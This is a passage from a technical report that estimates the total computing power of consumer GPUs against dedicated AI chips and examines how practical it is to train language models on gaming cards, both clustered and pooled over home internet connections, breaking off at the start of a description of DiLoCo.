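Nobody publishes sales by model, so the estimate sorts desktop cards into four groups for each period. "Slow" cards are GTX models, older Radeons and basic office cards. "Mainstream" cards perform like the RTX 3060 or its equivalent in other generations, and "fast" cards perform like the RTX 3070 and 3080 or their successors. "Top" cards are the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. The table gives the assumed share of each group and its rate in TFLOP/s.

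| Shipped | Slow | Mainstream | Fast | Top | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 60% at 7 | 30% at 26 | 10% at 40 | – | 16 |
| 2021–2022 | 30% at 8 | 45% at 25.5 | 22% at 48 | 3% at 71 | 27 |
| 2023–2024 | 21% at 10 | 47% at 30 | 29% at 65 | 3% at 165 | 40 |
| 2025–2026 | 16% at 15 | 45% at 40 | 37% at 75 | 2% at 209.5 | 52 |

These shares are judgments. The Steam survey supports the general pattern, with mid-range cards the most common and expensive ones rare, but the data can't be used to confirm the exact percentages. The assumptions imply about 1.9 million RTX 4090s and 1.6 million RTX 5090s in use. The combined 3.5 million is more than twice the 1.5 million estimated from Steam data. The higher total allows for cards that people bought for AI work and don't use for games.

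Boards from 2018 count at 6 TFLOP/s, because few of them had tensor cores. Notebook GPUs count at half the desktop average for the same period. The fastest notebook chips reach about half the rate of the desktop cards of the same name. Mid-range notebook chips come closer to their desktop versions, but manufacturers have also put many entry-level chips in notebooks.

The central case combines these rates with the six-year lifetime from the previous section. GPU counts are in millions, rates in TFLOP/s and totals in 10^21 FLOP/s.

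| Shipped | Desktop boards | Average rate | Notebook GPUs | Average rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 2019–2020 | 30 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 2021–2022 | 61 | 27 | 47 | 13.5 | 2.28 |
| 2023–2024 | 63 | 40 | 52 | 20 | 3.56 |
| 2025 to September 2026 | 80 | 52 | 49 | 26 | 5.43 |
| Total | 241 | | 185 | | 12.1 |

The total of 12.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s equals 12.2 million H100e, at 989 TFLOP/s per H100. The average GPU delivers about 28 TFLOP/s, between an RTX 3060 and an RTX 4060. GPUs shipped since the start of 2025 are 30% of the stock but provide 45% of its FLOP/s, while those from 2018 to 2020 are 17% of the stock and provide about 6%.

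A quick guess of 200 million cards at 50 TFLOP/s each gives 10^22 FLOP/s, or about 10 million H100e. This is close to the central case only because two errors cancel. The central case has about twice as many GPUs, but they are on average only slightly more than half as fast.

The estimate is probably slightly low for some cards. Many workstation cards, such as the RTX PRO 6000, do FP32 accumulation at full speed. If 5% of the desktop boards shipped since 2021 were workstation cards with twice the average rate, the total would rise by about 3%. AMD rates its RX 9070 XT at 195 TFLOP/s, far above the 75 assumed for fast cards of its generation, but there are too few of these cards to add more than a few percent to the total.

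### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low and high values | Result in million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of each period's GPUs | 30% lower, 35% higher | 8.5 to 16.5 |
| Median lifetime | 4 years, 9 years | 9.6 to 13.9 |
| Notebook rate relative to desktop | 40%, 70% | 11.5 to 13.5 |
| Notebook GPUs shipped since 2018 | 50 million fewer, 50 million more | 11.6 to 12.7 |

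The total is most sensitive to the average rate per card. For boards from 2023 and 2024, raising the share of slow cards from 21% to 50% would lower the average from 40 to about 29 TFLOP/s. Doubling the shares of fast and top cards, with fewer mainstream ones, would raise it to about 54. Public data doesn't rule out either mix, because the Steam survey covers only about a quarter of the estimated stock.

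Raising the assumed median GPU lifetime from four years to nine doubles the number of GPUs but increases their combined computing power by only 45%, because the extra GPUs are old and slow.

The low case combines a four-year lifetime with the lower rates and gives 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 6.7 million H100e. The high case combines a nine-year lifetime with the higher rates and gives 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or about 19 million H100e. Both are less likely than the central case because they require two inputs to be wrong in the same direction.

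A stricter minimum counts only the 110 million or so discrete GPUs that the Steam survey implies. These would amount to about 3 million H100e at the average rate of 28 TFLOP/s, or about 4.5 million at 40 TFLOP/s.

For the end of 2022, the new method gives about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s after conversion to FP32, including boards from before 2018. AI Impacts' best guess for early 2023 is a third higher, but it also covers integrated graphics and data center cards. The two methods share almost no data, so their fairly close agreement is somewhat reassuring, though AI Impacts' range is so wide that even a poor estimate could fall within it.

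### How many dedicated AI chips there are

The natural comparison is Epoch AI's count of the world's dedicated AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the data to January 8, 2026. The count originally covered chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch AI has since added the Chinese chip designer Cambricon.

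Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts chips sold and does not subtract those that have been retired. This should have little effect, because recent sales are much larger than old ones. Most of the confidence intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The estimates for Amazon are the least reliable and those for NVIDIA the most. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while statements by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, imply 3 million.

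The 15 million figure is well out of date. A May 2026 estimate by You puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. A total for 2026 has to be extrapolated from growth rates. Epoch AI found that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge of 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

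The quarterly rows in Epoch AI's data add up to 2.7, 3.0 and 3.9 million H100e for the first three quarters of 2025. Multiplying each by 2.5 gives a combined 24 million for the same quarters of 2026. Adding the 20 million from before brings the total to about 44 million at the end of September 2026. The total would be 39 million if quarterly sales doubled and 49 million if they tripled.

Two other figures give a similar total. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Multiplying the 16.5 million H100e sold by September 2025 by 2.6 gives 43 million. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that the largest AI data centers represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies 44 million in July. But the 12 million seems to include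 sites still under construction, so the match may be partly accidental. All three figures also rely on Epoch AI's data, so comparing them can't reveal an error in its sales estimates.

Not all chips sold are in use. You estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming that installation takes one quarter. With the same delay, about 34 million would have been operating in September 2026. If only operating dedicated chips are counted, consumer GPUs would have 36% as much computing power as dedicated chips, instead of 28%. The comparisons below use chips sold because Epoch AI counts those directly.

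### How the unit changes the ratio

An RTX 4090 has a higher FP32 rate than an H100, but only a third of the H100's FP16 rate with FP16 accumulation and a sixth with FP32 accumulation. The choice of unit has a similar effect on the total for all consumer GPUs. The table uses the central estimate of 425 million GPUs throughout and varies only the rate.

| Rate used | Consumer GPUs, million H100e | Relative to 44 million dedicated |
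|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | about 90 | more than 2 times |
| FP16 with FP16 accumulation | about 23 | about 0.5 times |
| 8-bit, as in Epoch AI's count | about 23 | about 0.5 times |
| FP16 with FP32 accumulation | 12 | 0.28 times |

The world's gaming PCs have more computing power than all its AI data centers when measured in FP32, but about a quarter as much when measured by the rate that training normally needs. The FP32 row understates the gaming PCs' lead, because the dedicated chips would come to far fewer than 44 million H100e in FP32. Newer AI chips improved much less in FP32 than in shorter formats. NVIDIA's B200, for example, has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit rate but only slightly more FP32 throughput.

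For inference with 8-bit models, a fair range for consumer GPUs is about twice the one above. All these rates cover only arithmetic and don't account for memory or the links between chips.

### From a large majority to about a quarter

The same method applied to earlier dates shows how quickly the balance has changed. Consumer GPUs are rated by their FP16 throughput with FP32 accumulation at every date, and both columns are in millions of H100e.

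| Date | Consumer and workstation | Dedicated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 5.3 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 6 to 9 |
| End of 2023 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| End of 2024 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| End of 2025 | 10.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| September 2026 | 12.2 | 44 | 0.28 |

Epoch AI's sales data for dedicated chips begins in 2022 and totals only 0.3 million H100e by the end of that year, but this leaves out every chip sold earlier. An older Epoch AI series tracks the total FLOP/s of NVIDIA's AI chips back to 2017. Its numbers are consistent with dense 16-bit rates. At 989 TFLOP/s per chip, its total for the H100 generation at the end of 2024 implies about 3 million chips, reasonably close to the 3.6 million in the newer data.

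The older series gives about 0.33 million H100e for the end of 2021. Adding later sales to this gives the lower figure of 0.6 million for 2022 and the figures for 2023 and 2024. The older series alone gives nearly 0.9 million for the end of 2022, because it implies more than twice as many A100 sales that year as the newer data. The newer data is probably better, because it is based on NVIDIA's reported revenue and roughly agrees with the company's later statements about sales. Consumer GPUs had most of the computing power under either estimate.

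Consumer GPUs held a large share of global AI computing power mainly because there were so few dedicated chips. Since the end of 2022, consumer computing power has grown by about 25% a year, as faster cards replaced slower ones, while dedicated capacity has roughly tripled each year. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, about as much computing power as all the dedicated AI chips in the world had at the end of 2023.

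In the central case, dedicated chips overtook consumer GPUs in the first quarter of 2025. Using the lower or higher rates for consumer GPUs moves that date to the last quarter of 2024 or the second quarter of 2025. Dedicated capacity was growing so fast that even a large error in the consumer total shifts the date by only a few months. At 8-bit rates, dedicated chips took the lead around the end of 2025.

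The ratio will probably keep falling. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in AI chip sales is slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, dedicated chips will reach about 113 million H100e in September 2027. Jon Peddie Research expects shipments of graphics boards to decline, so consumer GPUs might reach 14 million H100e by then, about an eighth of the total for dedicated chips.

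## Training on consumer GPUs gathered in one place

Comparing 12 million H100e of consumer GPUs with 44 million H100e of dedicated chips assumes that a FLOP/s is equally useful on both. That assumption is weakest for training, which needs the most memory and the most traffic between chips. Gaming cards do best at training when a few dozen high-end cards are in one building, with good servers and a fast network. Under these conditions, researchers have run training for models with up to 34 billion parameters at 60% to 70% of the cards' peak rate, which is more than many data centers reach. But these results come from small groups of expensive cards running specialized software, and training becomes less economical as the groups grow.

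### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The standard method is mixed-precision training, which uses 16-bit numbers for the matrix multiplications and 32-bit numbers for updating the model. It usually relies on Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning errors into changes to the parameters). For each parameter, the cards have to store:

- the parameter in a 16-bit format (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which shows how a change in the parameter would affect the error (2 bytes)
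- a 32-bit master copy, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits (4 bytes)
- Adam's running average of the gradient (4 bytes)
- Adam's running average of the squared gradient (4 bytes)

This adds up to 16 bytes per parameter. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. The table shows how many cards it takes just to hold these numbers.

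| Parameters | Memory | RTX 3060 (12 GB) | RTX 4090 (24 GB) | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | H100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 112 GB | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 billion | 512 GB | 43 | 22 | 16 | 7 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 94 | 47 | 35 | 14 |

The cards also need memory for activations, the intermediate results kept for calculating the gradients. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a single text of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Luo, Gao and colleagues put the activations at 68 GB. The usual remedy is to discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this saves 90% of the activation memory and adds 33% to the computation. The added computation is a second forward pass, which takes about half as much work as the backward pass and so about a third of the original total.

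Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and some systems use less. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 by omitting the master copy. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) stores the master copy and both of Adam's averages in 16 bits, and rounds at random so that the errors cancel out on average. Its 7-billion-parameter model still needs about 54 GB in total, more than any gaming card has.

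### Splitting the model between cards

In plain data parallelism, every card holds the whole model and processes different text. Sharding instead divides the stored numbers among the cards. Schultheis and Alistarh point out that the cards can divide up Adam's averages without any extra traffic. Dividing up the parameters does add traffic, because each card must then fetch every layer before using it, in both the forward and backward passes. For 7 billion parameters, that is 14 GB per pass, which takes at least 0.44 seconds over PCIe 4.0. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which DeepSpeed, a common training library, spent about 70% of its time on communication on consumer servers.

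Pipeline parallelism gives each card a few consecutive layers instead. The cards pass on only activations, so there is much less traffic, but cards at the end of the line sit idle until the first results arrive. With S stages and M small batches, the simplest schedule wastes this share of the time:

idle share = (S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1)

With eight pipeline stages, cards sit idle 47% of the time when there are eight batches and 10% when there are 64. Real models leave cards idle for longer because their layers don't divide evenly among the stages. Luo, Gao and colleagues found that cards were idle up to 30% of the time with existing schedules. Their system, RoundPipe, lets any card process any layer, which cuts idle time to below 4.5% in simulations.

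A third method, tensor parallelism, splits each layer between cards. The cards must exchange data within every layer, which makes the method too slow over PCIe to be of much use.

### Keeping the model in system memory

Offloading stores most of the numbers in the computer's main memory and sends each layer to the card when it is needed. How much this slows training depends on how much text the card processes per transfer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model requires sending its 14 GB of parameters to the card twice per pass through the data, which takes 1.1 seconds at the 26 GB/s that Yuan and colleagues give for PCIe 4.0. An RTX 4090 at its peak rate needs about 0.25 milliseconds of arithmetic per token. With more than about 4,000 tokens per pass, the arithmetic takes longer than the transfers, so the transfers can run during it without adding time.

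The optimizer usually runs on the CPU, which is slow. In one system that Luo, Gao and colleagues cite, updating a 32-billion-parameter model takes 9.6 seconds. RoundPipe runs the update in the background while the GPUs start the next step with slightly outdated parameters.

Yuan and colleagues trained models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on a single old card, an RTX 3090, at 30 to 35 TFLOP/s. They list the card's peak as 142 TFLOP/s, but that is the rate for FP16 accumulation. The card reached 42% to 49% of its 71 TFLOP/s peak for BF16 training. Offloading therefore solves the memory problem with a moderate loss of efficiency, but a single card is still slow. At the measured 341 tokens per second, training the 14-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take 26 years.

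Offloading also needs far more system memory than an ordinary gaming PC has. RoundPipe requires at least 161 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model and 653 GB for a 32-billion-parameter one. Solid-state drives hold more but are much slower. *MLP-Offload* (2025) reports that a training step for a 20-billion-parameter model took 0.4 seconds with everything in GPU memory and 67 seconds with offloading to a drive, about 170 times as long. The slowdown was about one-seventh as large for a 70-billion-parameter model on several machines, partly because those machines already spent much of their time communicating.

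### Synchronizing gradients

In data parallelism, the cards must combine their gradients at every step so that all of them apply the same update. For 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes, the gradients take up 14 GB. The usual method arranges N cards in a ring. They first add up the gradients piece by piece as the pieces travel around the ring, and then send the sums around it again. Each card therefore sends

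2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × 14 GB,

which approaches 28 GB as the number of cards grows, and it receives the same amount. The next table shows how long 28 GB takes in one direction. The last four rows use speeds that Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, measured on RTX 5090s.

| Link | GB/s | Time for 28 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100, rated | 450 | 0.06 s |
| PCIe 5.0 x16, rated | 64 | 0.44 s |
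| PCIe 4.0 x16, rated | 32 | 0.88 s |
| 8 cards in one server, modified driver | 27.3 | 1.0 s |
| 8 cards in one server, standard transfers | 14.8 | 1.9 s |
| 24 cards in three servers, modified driver | 19.9 | 1.4 s |
| 24 cards in three servers, standard network transfers | 8.9 | 3.2 s |

A three-second synchronization matters less the longer the cards compute between synchronizations. Suppose 48 RTX 4090s, with about the same combined peak throughput as eight H100s, train a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens per step. At half their peak rate, the arithmetic takes 42 seconds, so a 3.2-second synchronization adds less than 8%. With 768 cards and the same number of tokens per step, the arithmetic takes only 2.7 seconds, less time than the synchronization. The equivalent 128 H100s could synchronize in a fraction of a second, using NVLink inside each server and a faster network between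 servers.

Gaming hardware compares better card for card. An RTX 4090 has a fourteenth of the H100's link speed but also a sixth of its computing power, so its links are only 2.3 times slower relative to its computation. Matching the total computing power of a group of H100s, however, takes six times as many RTX 4090s, and each of them still has to send the full 28 GB. Excellent results from four or eight cards therefore may not show that thousands would work as well.

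Engineers can ease this limit by sending gradients while the backward pass is still running, or by combining data and pipeline parallelism. With eight pipeline stages, each card synchronizes only an eighth of the gradients. But adding cards still lowers the throughput of each one. When Luo, Cui and colleagues went from 24 to 96 RTX 5090s with the same number of tokens per step, throughput per card fell from 238 to 192 TFLOP/s, even though their model had only 2 billion parameters. They attribute the drop partly to gradient synchronization. Cards in different homes are connected by far slower links than any described here.

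### Missing and disabled features

Some of the slow communication is a product decision. The RTX 3090's generation was the last with an NVLink connector on any GeForce card.

NVIDIA also disables direct transfers between gaming cards over PCIe, so data must pass through the computer's main memory. Luo, Cui and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver, not the chip, enforces this limit. A modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver raised one-way bandwidth between two RTX 5090s from 31.5 to 56 GB/s and cut the delay before a transfer from 14.3 to 0.4 microseconds.

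They found a similar software lock on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a card exchange data with cards in other servers without going through main memory. Removing the lock more than doubled the speed across three servers. They withheld the details because of NVIDIA's license and warn that the company doesn't support such changes.

Better software can recover part of the loss without changing the driver. Schultheis and Alistarh replaced NVIDIA's standard communication library with direct memory copies, which run on separate circuits while the GPU's cores keep computing. This raised throughput from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second on four RTX 4090s training a 14-billion-parameter model in FP8. The same change made little difference on four L40S data center cards, which can communicate directly.

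### How busy the chips are

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into useful model arithmetic:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

Training a model with P parameters takes about 6P FLOP per token. The forward pass takes 2P, for one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes 4P. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. This term grows with the length of the text. Recomputing activations doesn't count as useful work.

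The choice of peak rate can change the calculated MFU by a factor of two on gaming cards. Sun and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 RTX 4090s at 116 TFLOP/s per card and reported an MFU of 35%. They divided by 330 TFLOP/s, the peak rate with FP16 accumulation, although their runs accumulated in FP32. The correct peak rate for FP32 accumulation is 165 TFLOP/s, which gives an MFU of 70%.

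*Quartet II* (2026) reports 92% on a single RTX 5090 for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the largest that fit in that setup. Luo, Cui and colleagues reached 73% in a production run on 24 cards, using FP8 for most of the arithmetic. They calculated that figure from the card's peak, weighted by the amount of work in each format. The throughput of their 96-card run implies 59% by the same method.

Utilization in data centers varies much more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s, and Meta reached 38% to 43% when it trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of about 20% for a small model on H100s. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% in steady operation on NVIDIA's newer B300s, and 18% when restarts are included. The model in that report uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes high utilization harder to reach.

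The table uses each chip's rate with FP32 accumulation. The figures for Sun and colleagues and for the 96-card run are recalculated from throughput.

| Model size | Chips | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1 RTX 5090 | 92% | *Quartet II* |
| 2 billion | 24 RTX 5090s | 73% | Luo, Cui and colleagues |
| 2 billion | 96 RTX 5090s | 59% | Luo, Cui and colleagues |
| 7 billion | 4 RTX 4090s | 69% | Schultheis and Alistarh |
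| 32 billion | 4 RTX 4090s | 65% | Schultheis and Alistarh |
| 13 billion | 64 RTX 4090s | 70% | Sun and colleagues |
| 34 billion | 64 RTX 4090s | 61% | Sun and colleagues |
| 13 billion | 32 A100s | 71% | Sun and colleagues |
| 1.7 billion | H100s, 400 in one phase | 20–21% | *Mecellem Models* |
| 6.9 billion | 128 H100s | 56% | *Deep Ignorance* |
| Mixture of experts | B300s | 18–21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

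Gaming cards have a high MFU partly because NVIDIA halves their peak rate for FP32 accumulation, which leaves plenty of memory bandwidth for the remaining arithmetic, so their high MFU doesn't show that they are better at training. An RTX 4090 can read about 6 bytes from memory per thousand FLOP, compared with about 3.4 for an H100. Data center chips have also become harder to keep busy. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that their FP16 rates doubled every 1.4 years, but their memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

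The consumer results also come from researchers who built special software for their tests, and some cover only a few training steps. Sun and colleagues averaged the last 10 of 100 steps. More ordinary software is slower. Schultheis and Alistarh found that LLaMA-Factory, a popular training program, ran half as fast as their own software with a 14-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, which implies an MFU of about 33% for LLaMA-Factory.

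Sun and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they ran both clusters. Their 64 RTX 4090s took 5.9 seconds per step for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 32 A100s took 6.1. Utilization was practically the same, so the ratio of peak rates predicted the actual relative speeds well.

They also reduced the number of texts per step from 128 to 32, to simulate the small share each card would get in a cluster of 2,048. Their results imply that throughput per card fell by roughly a fifth. That drop includes the effect of extra idle time in the pipeline, but not of the added load on a network connecting that many cards.

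### Gaming cards in a data center

Large gaming coolers blow hot air into the case, and many gaming cards take up three slots or more, while servers work best with slim cards that let air flow from front to back. Builders have made eight-card servers with RTX 4090s and 5090s, but these need special cases or different coolers. Eight RTX 5090s alone can draw 4.6 kilowatts.

Electricity is a bigger disadvantage. An RTX 4090 draws nearly four times as much power as an H100 per unit of dense FP16 arithmetic. The lower price can still make up for this if the buyer is short of money but not electricity. Sun and colleagues estimated that lower electricity bills would take about 24 years to make up for the higher price of their A100 cluster. The price difference matters less to a company with a fixed supply of power, because every gaming card would take electricity from a more efficient chip.

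Data center GPUs have error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs flipped bits. Most gaming cards lack it, although RTX 4090 owners can turn it on. A flipped bit often does no harm, but it can spoil a training run, which then has to restart from an earlier checkpoint. Sun and colleagues expect a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s to lose less than 5% to hardware failures. They base this on the failure rate of A100s, so the estimate is too low if gaming cards fail more often under constant load.

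The last obstacle is NVIDIA's driver license, under which GeForce software is "not licensed for datacenter deployment". The license also prohibits using the software for commercial hosting or bypassing its technical limits. Another version makes an exception for blockchain processing, so a warehouse of gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency but not train models.

The license doesn't stop the cards from working, and it probably deters large companies with a reputation and an NVIDIA contract to protect much more than it deters small hosts. Luo, Cui and colleagues write that the license leaves the RTX 5090 without a widely available public rental market, though some private providers confirmed prices close to the researchers' estimate of $0.31 per hour. Luo, Gao and colleagues give a price of $2.32 per hour for a server with eight RTX 4090s.

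### Useful FLOP/s by model size

The ranges below are for top gaming cards gathered in one place, and are given as a share of the cards' dense FP16 rate with FP32 accumulation. The low end of each range is for ordinary software, and the high end is for the best published systems.

| Model size | Useful share of peak | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 billion | 55% to 90% | Measured on 1 to 96 cards |
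| 7 to 14 billion | 33% to 70% | Measured on 1 to 64 cards |
| 30 to 34 billion | 30% to 65% | High end measured on 4 and 64 cards, low end assumed |
| 70 billion | 20% to 55% | Extrapolated |

An RTX 4090 would therefore contribute 55 to 115 useful TFLOP/s to training a model of 7 to 14 billion parameters. An H100 contributes about 400 to 550 at an MFU of 40% to 56%. Discounting gaming cards heavily for low utilization in this setting is probably a mistake, because well-tuned cards can match or beat the utilization of typical data center runs.

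The 70-billion-parameter row is much less certain. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of this size takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 1,024 RTX 4090s running at 40% of its peak would need about 100 days. This is feasible in theory, but requires more than ten times as many cards as the largest run in the table above. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters on many thousands of gaming cards, synchronization would probably reduce utilization further.

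Few of the world's consumer GPUs resemble the ones in these experiments. The estimated 3.5 million RTX 4090s and 5090s in use provide about 0.66 million H100e, or 5% of total consumer GPU compute. Cards with 8 or 12 GB of memory can be used for training with enough offloading, but it takes dozens of them to match an H100.

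## What happens when home computers are pooled over the internet

Most consumer GPUs are in homes with ordinary internet connections, and they sit idle for part of the day. Pooled home computers can do a lot of work when a task splits into independent pieces, but ordinary model training doesn't split that way. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a public training run that used 330 contributors' machines over 40 days. Most of the machines had gaming or workstation cards, and the run's average useful throughput was about that of 23 H100s in a data center.

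### How much of the stock could work on one task

The capacity of a home network is a product of five factors:

usable FLOP/s = cards × share of owners taking part × (hours per day ÷ 24) × peak rate × efficiency

Suppose that 1% of the owners of the world's 425 million consumer GPUs take part for eight hours a day. The average card has a peak rate of 28 TFLOP/s, and contributors' machines in Pluralis-8B put about 20% of their peak into useful arithmetic. The result is

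425 million × 0.01 × 8/24 × 28 TFLOP/s × 0.2 ≈ 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so this network would match 20,000 H100s. That is a large cluster, but only about 1/1,500 of the raw total for consumer GPUs.

The number of suitable cards can also be much smaller than 425 million. If the task needs 24 GB of graphics memory, most of the eligible computing power is in the estimated 3.5 million RTX 4090s and 5090s. With the same participation, hours and efficiency, these cards would match about 1,100 H100s.

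### How many owners have taken part

The best evidence on unpaid participation comes from Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move. Many volunteers joined in early 2020, when it began to study the coronavirus. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov 2020, AnandTech) reported that the project exceeded 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s that March, with nearly 430,000 GPUs and 4.63 million processor cores. That number of GPUs is about 0.1% of today's consumer stock. It overstates how many worked at once, because the project counted a machine as active if it had returned any work in the previous 50 days.

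Folding@home announced in April 2020 that it had passed the 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the project's later peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Users of the Folding@home forum pointed out in *Over 2 exaflops!* that this figure converts the GPUs' work into the number of operations an ordinary processor would need. Counted in the GPUs' own operations, the total was a little over 10^18 FLOP/s.

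Epoch AI calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak throughput could complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This assumes that every reported operation would be useful for training, which is generous for the cards of 2020. But 430,000 of today's average cards, running continuously at 20% efficiency, would deliver the same 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The calculation also assumes that a training run could attract as many volunteers as Folding@home did during the pandemic, which is harder to justify.

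Payment attracts far more hardware. Ethereum mining used an estimated 11 to 25 million cards in 2022, dozens of times as many as Folding@home had. The 1% in the example above falls between these two levels, and a project that pays its participants could plausibly reach it.

Several companies now try to pay PC owners for AI work. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes startups that pitch an "Airbnb for AI inference" and whose profitability is unproven. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) reports on a Microsoft patent for training AI on idle gaming PCs and possibly rewarding their owners, but a patent does not mean that Microsoft will offer such a service. Reliable totals are scarce for the cards listed on rental marketplaces and scarcer for the cards actually rented, which are the only ones that would count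 as working capacity.

Owners of mid-range cards may stay out of this market because electricity could use up their rental income. The eight-card server price in the previous section implies a rental price of $0.29 per hour for an RTX 4090. At $0.17 per kilowatt-hour, a PC with that card drawing 550 watts uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour, which leaves the owner 20 cents before the marketplace takes its fee. An RTX 3060 priced at the same rate per FLOP/s would earn 4.5 cents an hour, all of which would go to electricity if the PC drew 270 watts.

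### Fortnite's 30 gigawatts

In 2026 Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, said that players of its game Fortnite have about 30 gigawatts of computing power, according to Zuhair's article *Fortnite Gamers' PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*. The comparison with supercomputers comes from the headline, not from the remarks the article attributes to Sweeney.

Tim Sweeney's estimate of 30 gigawatts for the Fortnite community's computing power is possible only as a total for machines that never all run at the same time. According to Traders Union's *Tim Sweeney calculates Fortnite community has 30 gigawatts of computing power*, he assumed 350 watts to 1 kilowatt per console or high-end PC. That implies 30 to 86 million machines, which is fewer than Fortnite's 110 to 120 million monthly players, but many of them play on phones or small consoles that draw far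 less than 350 watts. The game's record for a single day, as of November 2023, was 44.7 million players, according to Fortune. Even if all of them had played at once at 350 watts each, their machines would have drawn under 16 gigawatts.

Whether pooled gaming machines outperform the combined Top 500 supercomputers depends on the numerical precision. Frontier delivers about 1.19 exaFLOPS (1.19 × 10^18 FLOP/s), according to *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing*. Few machines on the list are that large, so the combined total is probably a few tens of exaFLOPS. Thirty million gaming machines at 10 TFLOP/s each would total 300 exaFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). But the Top 500 ranks computers by 64-bit arithmetic, which GeForce cards perform at 1/64 of their FP32 rate. If all the machines had such cards, they would reach about 5 exaFLOPS, less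 than the Top 500 total.

Gigawatts are a poor unit for comparing gaming machines with AI data centers. At 28 TFLOP/s each, 30 to 86 million gaming machines have the same peak throughput as 0.85 to 2.4 million H100s. A data center would need roughly 1 to 3.5 gigawatts to run that many H100s, including servers and cooling.

### Why folding splits up and training doesn't

Simulating how a protein folds could take thousands of years on one computer. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, a paper from Folding@home, explains that researchers found ways to divide the problem into smaller simulations that run independently. A volunteer's PC downloads one of these "work units", runs it alone and sends back the result. If the PC never returns a result, the project can give the unit to someone else. Cryptocurrency mining is even easier to divide, because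 no guess depends on any other.

Ordinary training can't be divided this way, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. The PCs would have to combine their gradients at every step, and for a model with 7 billion parameters each of them would send about 28 GB. That is 224 gigabits, so over an uplink of 100 Mbit/s it takes

224,000 Mbit ÷ 100 Mbit/s = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes.

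With 4 million tokens per step, training on 140 billion tokens takes 35,000 steps, and sending the data alone would take two and a half years. More participants wouldn't shorten this. Epoch AI puts the typical home upload speed at only 60 Mbit/s, and at that speed each exchange takes over an hour. It calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need 5,000 years.

### Synchronizing rarely and sending less

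In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same parameters, θ.
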